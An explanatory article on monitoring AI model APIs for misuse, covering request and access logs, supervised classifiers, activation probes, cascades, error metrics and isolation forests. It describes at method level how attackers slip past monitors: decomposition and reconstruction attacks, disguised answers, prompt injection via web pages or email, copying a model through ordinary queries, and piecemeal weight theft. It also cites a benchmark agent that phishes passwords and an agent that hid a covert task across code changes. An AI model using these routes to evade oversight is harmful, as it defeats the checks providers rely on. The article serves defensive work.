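# Supervised and unsupervised anomaly detection for monitoring AI model APIs and data access

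## What is monitored and how the two kinds of detector differ

Anomaly detection is the search for records that depart from the usual pattern in a dataset. Banks use it on card payments, and network administrators use it on logins. Companies that serve AI models use it to find abuse. Their customers reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A few of those customers want help with a crime, or want to collect enough of the model's answers to train a copy. The companies also worry that an employee, or an intruder with a stolen password, may bypass the API and take the model itself.

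Detectors for this work come in two main kinds. A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and it scores new activity by its resemblance to the harmful ones. An unsupervised detector learns what activity usually looks like, without labels of misuse, and gives each new item an anomaly score that measures how far it departs from the usual pattern. With both kinds, the operator picks a threshold, and any score above it raises an alert.

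### The three streams

Operators monitor the requests that customers send and the outputs that the model returns. They also monitor access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its training data, and credentials such as keys and passwords.

For requests, a typical log entry looks like the example in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the logging guide for Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud division hosts models. Slightly abridged:

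```
timestamp         2024-01-15T12:00:00Z
accountId         123456789012
identity          MyRole / session-name
operation         Converse
model             Claude Sonnet 4
requestMetadata   team: orchestrator; environment: production
input             25 tokens, plus the request body
output            150 tokens, plus the response body
```

Bedrock fills in every field of its invocation log except the metadata, which the caller supplies. An attacker can write anything there, so a detector should give it little weight. Detectors also can't score calls that aren't logged, and Bedrock logs none until the customer switches logging on. Even then, it logs only calls through one of the service's endpoints.

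The entry already contains the model's answer, so requests and outputs often arrive in the same row. Outputs count as a separate stream because operators score them separately. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's free content classifier, prints the result for a still from a war film. These are five of its lines:

```
flagged                  true
violence                 0.860   (violation: true)
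violence/graphic         0.377   (violation: false)
harassment/threatening   0.002   (violation: false)
illicit                  0.0005  (violation: false)
```

Generated text gets the same fields, with a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories. The result has an ID but no customer name or time, so the operator must join it to the request log to find out who keeps triggering it. When an application streams its answer word by word, the scores arrive only after the model has finished writing, when the user may already have read the text.

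For access, AWS gives an example from CloudTrail, its audit log, in which somebody downloads a file:

```
eventTime             2024-11-22T17:12:25Z
eventName             GetObject
userName              myUserName
sourceIPAddress       192.0.2.0
userAgent             aws-cli/2.18.5
key                   product-info.json
bytesTransferredOut   28441
```

This entry records a download of 28 kilobytes of product information. A download of model weights would produce the same fields with a far larger byte count. The entry contains no text for a content classifier to assess, but an analyst can check whether this person usually downloads this file, from this address, in this quantity.

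### Labels, and the labels hidden in "unsupervised"

OpenAI's moderation model is a supervised classifier. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), its training set combines de-identified real traffic, expert annotation and synthetic examples, with active learning (a method for choosing the examples most worth labelling by hand). The model recognises thirteen predefined kinds of content, and model copying is not one of them. A customer who sent a million harmless trivia questions to train a rival model on the answers would probably score near zero in every category.

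Strictly speaking, an unsupervised detector learns from raw traffic, including attacks, and relies on attacks being rare and different from the rest. Much of the published work described as unsupervised instead uses benign-only detectors, which are trained on data presumed harmless. Textbooks also call this approach one-class classification or novelty detection, and some classify it as semi-supervised learning.

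*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a way to detect model copying without any examples of attacks. The method starts with a pool of past harmless queries and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. It then draws pairs of batches from the pool and measures the distance between the two batches in each pair. These distances show how much harmless traffic normally varies, and the threshold is set near the top of their range. A new batch of traffic raises an alert if its distance from the pool exceeds the threshold.

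The detector still needs the pool, and every query in it is assumed to be harmless. That assumption is reasonably safe in the experiments, because the normal queries came from public collections such as film reviews and reading-comprehension questions. A provider can't be as sure about its own logs. If somebody was already copying the model while the provider gathered its pool, the detector will treat further copying of that kind as normal.

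A clean sample is a weak label, because it marks thousands of items as harmless without anyone having read them. This labeling takes little effort and is mostly right, since misuse is rare. It is least reliable against a patient attacker who was active before the sample was collected. The source of the clean data and who checked it therefore matter when judging a product sold as unsupervised. Liu and colleagues treat contamination of the data pool as something to test, which seems right.

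### What the detector scores

A builder has to decide what to score before choosing between the two kinds of detector. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by the part of the record it reads, the points at which it computes a score, and the function that computes it. Most discussion of detectors concerns the function, but the part of the record the monitor reads limits what any function can detect.

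Scoring each request on its own takes the least compute and lets the operator block a request before the model answers. It fails against a decomposition attack, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocuous requests. Pramod and colleagues define these attacks as ones where the requests together achieve the goal but no single request does. Their benchmark includes 582 such attacks of three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. Even a perfect classifier of single requests would miss all of them, because no individual request is harmful.

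Scoring the whole conversation lets a monitor consider related steps together. At step 14 of one of the benchmark's transcripts, an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as email) drafts a message meant to trick people into revealing their passwords. It commits to sending the message at step 25. It then collects the passwords and logs in, but doesn't email the stolen data to the attacker until steps 67 and 68. By then, a monitor that reads the whole exchange has plenty of evidence to use.

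However, giving a monitor more text does not always help. Pramod and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitors often did better when shown less. They also cite a study in which an agent spread a covert task over many code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, but one that tracked accumulating suspicion caught it.

Detection also depends on which part of the conversation the monitor evaluates. In a prompt injection attack, the hostile instruction is in a web page or email that the agent reads, and the user has done nothing wrong. Monitors that evaluated the content of the conversation scored a random attack of this kind higher than a random harmless conversation 52% of the time, which is close to chance. For monitors that evaluated the agent's own actions, the figure reached 99%.

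Some misuse is spread over several conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who use a model to get remote jobs under false identities. They ask for a cover letter in one session and for answers to interview questions in another. Each request looks like one that thousands of honest applicants make, so only a monitor that keeps a record across sessions has a chance of detecting the misuse.

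Microsoft monitors both individual requests and customers for the OpenAI models it hosts. Classifiers first check each prompt and answer. A separate component then scores the customer, taking into account how often the classifiers flagged content, how severe that content was, and signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). When the indicators point to abuse, Microsoft may review a sample of that customer's prompts and answers, first with automated tools and then with human reviewers if necessary. This should work well on a customer who keeps trying forbidden things. To the extent that the score is a count of classifier hits, it does little to catch the false job applicant, whose requests don't trigger the classifiers.

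The largest unit is the traffic window, a batch of requests scored together. Liu and colleagues allow a window to hold the queries from one account, the queries from a group, or all queries that arrive in a short interval. Their windows held 1,500 queries. The detector flagged 59% of windows when attackers supplied 5% of the queries (75), 93.7% when they supplied 10%, and all windows when they supplied 25% or more. It flagged 0.3% of harmless windows. Many of the attack queries were passages or questions drawn from encyclopedia text, which a reader could not have recognized as part of an attack.

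The alert identifies only a window, so somebody still has to find the 75 queries and the people behind them. Detectors that monitor smaller units can miss accounts involved in a distillation attack, in which a rival collects a model's outputs at scale, without permission, to train another model. According to *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), alarms based on content identify only the accounts whose questions reveal the attack, usually a minority.

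The same choice arises with access logs. If an employee copies a weights file in small pieces over a month, each download may look normal, but adding up the month's downloads reveals an unusual total.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

An anomaly score measures strangeness. Operators care about harm, and the two come apart in both directions, as these cases show:

| | Looks ordinary | Looks unusual |
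|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | A developer asks the model to explain an error message. | A retailer sends 200,000 product descriptions for translation in one night. A clinic's faulty software repeats the same query for hours. |
| **Harmful** | A person with a false identity asks for a cover letter. An engineer with normal access copies a weights file during office hours. | A week-old account sends thousands of requests built on one template. Somebody uses a stolen key to download weights from a country where the company has no staff. |

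An unsupervised detector can separate the left column from the right but not the top row from the bottom, because its score doesn't measure harm. The retailer and the week-old account may get identical scores, so a person has to look into both. The first two limitations listed in the Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* match the two awkward cells: a baseline may not cover the full variety of legitimate use, and a skilled attacker can blend in with normal traffic.

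A supervised classifier is better at detecting harm that looks ordinary, if similar cases have been labelled. But it can also flag harmless material that resembles harmful material. The film still above correctly scored 0.86 for violence, even though it showed a scene from a film. OpenAI warns developers that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful request, and advises them to treat the scores as signals rather than as decisions to block.

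Whether a case looks ordinary or unusual depends on how much activity is examined together. Thousands of encyclopedia questions look ordinary one at a time but unusual as a batch. Examining more activity together can also make an honest customer, such as the retailer, look unusual, and an automatic rule could then suspend the account.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that a detector scores 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks:

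| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Harmless requests** | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (99 of 9,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks (90 of 189, or 48%). Slightly more than half of the alerts are therefore false alarms, even though the detector is rather good.

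Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are attacks, which is 1% here. If attacks become rarer, the same detector will have lower precision. Recall and the false-positive rate don't change, so researchers prefer them for comparing detectors. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, because misuse is much rarer in practice than in benchmarks. They instead report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%. That limit is high for a busy API. At a 10% false-positive rate, the detector in the table would raise 990 false alarms alongside its 90 hits, and its precision would drop to 8%.

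A rate also means little without its unit. The 0.3% that Liu and colleagues report is a share of windows of 1,500 queries each, so it isn't comparable to a false-positive rate for single requests.

In live use, an operator can fill in the "flagged" column of the table by reviewing the alerts, which is enough to calculate precision. The 10 missed attacks are among 9,811 unflagged items that nobody has reviewed. To estimate the true-positive rate, the operator has to plant known attacks or review a sample of unflagged traffic. The sample would have to be large because attacks are so rare.

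### The older argument from intrusion detection

Intrusion detection split into the same two approaches decades ago. It began with administrators reading logs for unusual events, such as activity on the account of a user who was on holiday. One approach automated this work with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks that software could match against traffic. The other followed Dorothy Denning, who proposed in 1986 that a system should model its users' normal behaviour and flag departures from it. Signatures miss any attack that nobody has described yet. Models of normal behaviour were meant to catch new attacks, but they also produced many false alarms.

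In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed that researchers published many anomaly detectors but hardly anyone ran one on a real network. They argued that this was because machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen before than at finding new things. Its successes, such as spam filtering, come from tasks with plenty of examples of every class. A detector that has seen only normal traffic must treat everything outside its examples as suspect, which works only if the examples cover normal behaviour almost completely. Network traffic is too varied for that. Each false alarm also takes an analyst's time, and an alert that means "unusual" leaves the analyst to work out whether anything is wrong.

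Classifiers trained on known attacks may not find new ones. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) tested three machine-learning detectors for industrial networks by leaving some attacks out of their training data. The detectors largely failed to find the attacks they had not trained on, and training them on one attack at a time did little to help them detect the others. In practice, they behaved much like signature systems.

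It is less clear how far Sommer and Paxson's 2010 argument applies to AI services. A general-purpose model's traffic is, if anything, more varied than a network's, because customers can make any kind of request. Liu and colleagues' comparison gives the argument some support, since all six of the other detection methods they tested flagged between 7% and 17% of harmless windows. Their own method flagged only 0.3% in the same test, which is a fair counterexample. But it looks for one threat, and the normal traffic in each test came from a narrow source, such as film reviews or medical questions. Sommer and Paxson had recommended keeping a detector's scope narrow. A detector that has to learn what is normal for every customer of a general-purpose API at once faces a problem much closer to the one they described.

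## Training a classifier on known misuse

Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning succeeds where people can supply plenty of examples of every class. Developers who build a supervised misuse classifier try to meet that condition. They define harmful and harmless use, collect labelled examples of both, train a model on them, set the threshold using harmless traffic, and then connect the classifier to the live service.

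Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of this process. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system, leaving out some details for security. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement. Anthropic built both systems to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The tests in the two papers cover only that kind of content, so they don't show how well the method would work on other misuse, such as fraud.

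### Writing down the rules

Sharma and colleagues began with a list of rules in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless categories include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals.

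The choice of harmless training examples affects what a classifier learns to detect. If the builder contrasts chemical weapons questions only with general chat, the classifier will probably flag chemistry in general. The researchers found that they had to specify permitted content to limit needless refusals. When they later worked to reduce false positives, one of their main changes was to expand the list of harmless content.

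Written rules are easy to inspect and change. If a new threat appears, the team can add a category, generate examples of it and retrain the classifier.

### Where the labels come from

Very few customers ask for help with nerve gas, so an operator's logs don't contain enough examples to train a classifier. Sharma and colleagues generated examples with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to be useful but not to refuse harmful requests. The model wrote queries for the categories in the constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to each query. Another model filtered out accidental refusals.

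The team generated more examples from these by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and applying known jailbreak techniques. They also automated some red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) by giving a helpful-only model descriptions of known techniques and asking it to write new attacks, including some that run over several turns.

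Synthetic examples can cover harms that nobody has attempted yet, and they come already labelled. But they are biased towards what the rule-writers thought of and how the generating model writes. A model playing a poisoner probably asks clearer questions than a real poisoner would. The labels also reflect what the generator was asked to produce, so a vague or mistaken answer may still be labelled harmful. Varying the examples seems to help with the bias, since detection generally improved as one team added more kinds of transformation.

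Anthropic took additional harmless examples from outside contractors' queries rather than from its customers' conversations. Contractors' questions are probably tidier than the public's. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could yield better classifiers.

Human red-teamers invent tricks that a generator would not, but they are usually competing for a prize. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, participants could earn up to $15,000 per report for getting detailed answers to ten set questions. A model graded each answer against a checklist of expected facts, and the best results came mostly from exploiting the checklist. Some participants reworded a harmful question until it sounded innocent. Others got very long answers, which scored points because of their length. A classifier trained on those transcripts would partly learn to recognise behaviour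 specific to the contest. The sample is also skewed towards easier questions, since more than thirty reports answered the easiest and only four answered the hardest.

Past enforcement cases are conversations from accounts that the operator has already caught. They contain real customers attempting misuse, which the other two sources lack. However, existing detectors found these cases, so a classifier trained on them mostly learns to detect what those detectors already catch. Misuse that the detectors missed is either absent from the training data or, worse, labeled "harmless".

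The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, describes a test set for the company's misuse monitor. The set combines borderline and plausibly high-risk cases from production traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators want the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in production. Each source misses different cases, so combining them is safer than relying on any one.

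### The 2025 system

Sharma and colleagues made the classifiers by fine-tuning existing language models (training them further) on the labelled examples. An input classifier scored the customer's prompt. An output classifier scored the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) and stopped the answer as soon as the score crossed the threshold. Larger classifiers and larger training sets both improved detection.

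About 183 active red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on the first prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. But the prototype was so strict that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

The team traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A builder therefore has to test the deployed system as well as the classifier.

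For a second version, the researchers calibrated the thresholds on harmless text. They tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. The false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. It had to stay at or below 5% on single-turn WildChat queries, and it could rise by at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals.

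This version covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a set of synthetic jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It also refused an additional 0.38% of production traffic, or about 19 of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this increase was not statistically significant. When the team applied the same method to the prototype's broader constitution, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

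In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week and left the classifiers unchanged. It counted 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions, and estimated that they spent a total of 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got past all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

### Judging the answer together with the question

Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that further testing showed could get past the 2025 design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could interpret it without the prompt. The design scored prompts and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together.

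These tricks make the model less useful to the attacker, because it reasons less well when it also has to maintain a disguise. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The researchers found the gap between the two attacks worrying, since it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

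Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of its prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the growing answer in batches of tokens. The team's standard input classifier worked well when they applied it to the whole exchange, so they didn't need a new training method.

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that answers more than five of eight set questions. Each of those answers must get at least half the checklist score that an unguarded model's answer would get. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute because a larger model had to score all of the output.

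### Passing suspicious exchanges up

A cascade reduces the compute needed by running a lightweight classifier on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first flags. The first classifier can tolerate many false alarms because a flag triggers a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic compares this to escalating a case to a manager.

The cost is easy to work out. Suppose that the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cheap one costs *c* units, and the cheap one escalates a share *e* of the traffic:

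```
average cost per exchange  =  c + e
```

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from newer models and better engineering, since the updated second stage used a third as much compute even without a cascade.

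The first stage used most of the compute, so the next large saving had to come from there. If that stage used almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, average compute would fall to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure. The final system achieved this by using a probe, described below, as its first stage.

The second stage of a cascade cannot catch an attack that the first stage passes as harmless, because only flagged traffic reaches it. In the first cascade, the team set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of their own red-team examples. This protects well against attacks that resemble those examples, but its protection against other attacks is less certain.

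### Probes on the model's activations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to work out the next token, and the software then normally discards them. A linear probe puts them to a second use. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

```
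z_t  =  w · a_t + b
p_t  =  σ(z_t)  =  1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))
```

Here *a_t* is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns the raw score *z_t*, which can be any number, into *p_t*, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Training finds values of *w* and *b* that work well on the labelled examples.

The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all of them needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

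A probe that scores every token has many chances to be wrong, and a single token with an oddly high score could block a harmless answer. The researchers therefore averaged the raw score over the latest 16 tokens:

```
s_t  =  (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16
```

The smoothed score *s_t* rises only if the evidence of harm persists. In tests, a window of around 16 tokens worked best, and shorter or much longer windows did worse. In live use, an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight, replaces the window because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

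The labels caused a subtler problem, because each one describes a whole exchange but the probe has to score the exchange before it ends. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question about laboratory glassware, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would label the opening "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other, which would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for a harmless question.

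The solution was to give the positions in an exchange different weights in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

```
loss  =  sum over t of   v_t × BCE(y, σ(s_t))
v_t   =  e^(s_t/τ)  /  (sum over all positions u of e^(s_u/τ))
```

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. A softmax computes the weights *v_t*, which add up to 1 and are largest where the smoothed score is highest. The setting τ controls how strongly the softmax favours the highest scores, and the researchers used τ = 1.

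With that setting, a position with a score of +3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. In a harmful exchange, the loss therefore depends mostly on the passage where the harm appears, and a low score for the harmless opening adds almost nothing. The same weighting heavily penalizes false alarms in harmless exchanges. If one position in a 1,000-token exchange scores +3 and the rest score −4, that position has about half the total weight. This suits a system in which one flag is enough to cut off the answer.

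The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. The probe missed the most attacks without smoothing or weighting. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. The full version, which used activations from every layer, missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and versions with fewer layers did worse. The full version did better than the first cascade's low-compute classifier and almost as well as its high-compute one. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

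The researchers trained the probe on scores from a larger classifier, so it may have learned some of that classifier's mistakes. Performance was similar when they used the original synthetic labels instead, which suggests that any such mistakes had little effect.

The probe's scores also agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Detectors that make different mistakes can partly correct each other, and averaging the probe's and classifier's scores caught more attacks than using either alone. In the final system, the probe scores everything. When its score passes a threshold, the system calls the separate classifier and combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

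Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to deceive, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. That is plausible, but the red teams tested whole systems, so their results don't isolate the probe's contribution.

### What the tests measured

The team ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system's decisions did not affect customers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of those exchanges. The full system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

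The 0.05% figure is the share of all traffic that was flagged, including any real attacks the system caught. Anthropic describes it slightly differently, as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The share of traffic wrongly flagged can't exceed 0.05%, but the figure doesn't show what share of the flags were correct or how many attacks got through. The number of daily alerts at such a rate depends on the volume of traffic.

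It is tempting to compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 and conclude that needless refusals fell by seven-eighths. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the 2025 design, however, and their version refused only 0.073% of production traffic:

| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025 design, rebuilt** | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
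| **Exchange classifier** | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| **First cascade** | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| **Final system with probe** | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The reduction in compute is larger and better supported. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.

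The evidence on robustness is encouraging but less precise. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. None found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. But a rate calculated from one success is very uncertain. If the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is above the 0.019 measured for the rebuilt 2025 design. The systems are also harder to compare because they guarded different models, and the team changed the prizes and half of the questions between rounds.

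Bounty participants also found no jailbreak that made the first cascade answer every question in full. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Because the result depends on the attackers' skill, the bounty participants' failure to find such a jailbreak for the final system is weaker evidence of its robustness than 1,736 hours of testing might suggest.

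### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade but divides the work differently. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI says that fast classifiers first decide whether a conversation concerns either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Some of these classifiers use the model's activations, and others are updated versions of older topic classifiers. If any classifier flags a conversation, the system sends it to the second tier.

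The second tier is a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It determines which category in a written taxonomy of threats, if any, an answer falls under, and blocks high-risk answers. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers that monitor the answer while the model is writing it. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check to decide whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm at this stage only delays the customer's answer briefly.

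Topics are easier to label than intentions, and people disagree about them less. But a topic filter escalates the biology student along with the would-be poisoner, which leaves more work for the second tier. Anthropic's probe already tries to separate the two, which requires a harder judgement at the first tier, where any misuse it misses never reaches the second.

OpenAI's reasoner resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, a model the company has released for others to run. A developer gives the model a written policy and the text to classify, and can revise the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this approach for new or changing harms, and for developers with too few examples to train a good classifier. However, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality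 labelled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model can also be slow and expensive to run, which is a good reason to put a fast filter in front of it.

The two companies' results are hard to compare because they ran different tests. OpenAI tested its reasoner on deliberately difficult examples and found that it performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. SecureBio, an outside tester, tested the model and its safeguards together on biology requests. They refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, which is a substantial burden for biologists.

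The red-team results for Astra again depended on who was attacking and what they knew. Four private organisations, which were told which stage had blocked each attempt, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and to internal policies, found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit software flaws. OpenAI then added mitigations.

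OpenAI also reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors, and may restrict or ban them. Business customers can give OpenAI an identifier for each of their users, so that it can act against one person without cutting off a whole application. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a critique of the safeguards for an earlier product, objects to relying on bans because a banned user can open another account.

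This work continues after a model ships. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one. The blogger thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance with GPT-6.2, the successor to Astra, and adjusted the model's refusal boundaries.

### The need to describe the threat first

Anthropic has since extended its classifiers beyond weapons. For Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, they flag requests related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The 0.05% flag rate may not hold across this wider range, since Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had tuned the safeguards to be stricter than ideal and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

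When a biology question triggers Fable 5's safeguards, the system switches the user to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, so many of the earlier ones were probably unnecessary. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity, accepting that this would still block some harmless work.

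OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and it let users retry a prompt on a weaker model. A weaker answer annoys an honest customer less than a refusal does, so the developer can set a lower classifier threshold.

All of these classifiers depend on somebody having already identified the threat. Anthropic can write a rule about purifying restricted chemicals because experts know that this is a step towards a weapon. Classifiers often miss kinds of attack that were absent from their training data, as the industrial-network experiments showed. A model that works from a written policy needs fewer examples, but somebody still has to think of a form of misuse before they can write a rule about it.

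The description also has to fit the material that the classifier scores. For example, a rule against false job applicants doesn't help a classifier that scores exchanges if the exchange contains only an ordinary cover letter. Anthropic evidently thinks that some requests reveal distillation, since Fable 5's classifiers cover it, but someone who copies a model by asking ordinary questions can still get past them.

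## Scoring departures from normal with isolation forests and autoencoders

A customer who copies a model by asking ordinary questions may still have unusual habits. The account may run all night, or send ten times as many requests as a typical customer, all built on one template. An unsupervised detector can pick this up. Two common methods are isolation forests, which count how many random cuts it takes to separate an account from the others, and autoencoders, which compress and rebuild an account's record and measure how much the result differs from the original.

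### Turning a day of logs into five numbers

Both methods work on a feature vector, a fixed list of numbers that describes one account on one day. The operator can compute most of these numbers by adding up the account's entries in the request log. Useful features include the number of requests and tokens, the account's active hours, the share of requests that returned an error, and the topic spread. Topic spread is the average distance between the embeddings of the account's requests and their midpoint, so an account that fills in one template all day scores low.

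The features come in different units, so the builder standardises them by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (a measure of how much accounts usually vary). Requests and tokens need a logarithm first. Otherwise a few huge customers would stretch the scale so far that all the others looked alike. Here is an invented account:

| Feature | This account | Average | Standard deviation | Standardised value |
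|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests (log10)** | 4.0 (10,000 requests) | 3.0 | 0.5 | +2 |
| **Tokens (log10)** | 7.0 (10 million tokens) | 6.0 | 0.5 | +2 |
| **Hours active** | 24 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| **Error rate** | 1% | 3% | 2 points | −1 |
| **Topic spread** | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −2 |

The choice of features limits what either method can find. This vector leaves out the text and order of the requests, so the false job applicant's few ordinary requests produce an ordinary vector. It also describes only one account. If the customer above split the work evenly across ten accounts, each would send 1,000 requests and a million tokens, which is exactly average. Finding the split requires a detector that compares whole traffic windows.

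### Isolation forest

Most earlier detectors built a profile of normal data and looked for items that didn't fit. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, proposed separating the unusual items directly. Their method builds many random trees, each in the same way:

1. Draw a random sample of accounts.
2. Pick one feature at random, and a random value between its lowest and highest values in the sample.
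3. Send the accounts below that value down one branch and the rest down the other.
4. Repeat on each branch until every account is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.

An account's path length is the number of cuts between the top of the tree and the account's final position. An account with extreme values tends to end up alone after a few cuts, while one whose values are similar to many others' needs many. Weka's *IsolationForest*, a widely available implementation, builds 100 trees from samples of 256 by default.

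Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact expected path length for data with a single feature. With the values in ascending order, it is:

```
E[h(x_i)]  =  sum over j = 2 … i     of  (x_j − x_(j−1)) / (x_i − x_(j−1))
           +  sum over j = i+1 … n   of  (x_j − x_(j−1)) / (x_j − x_i)
```

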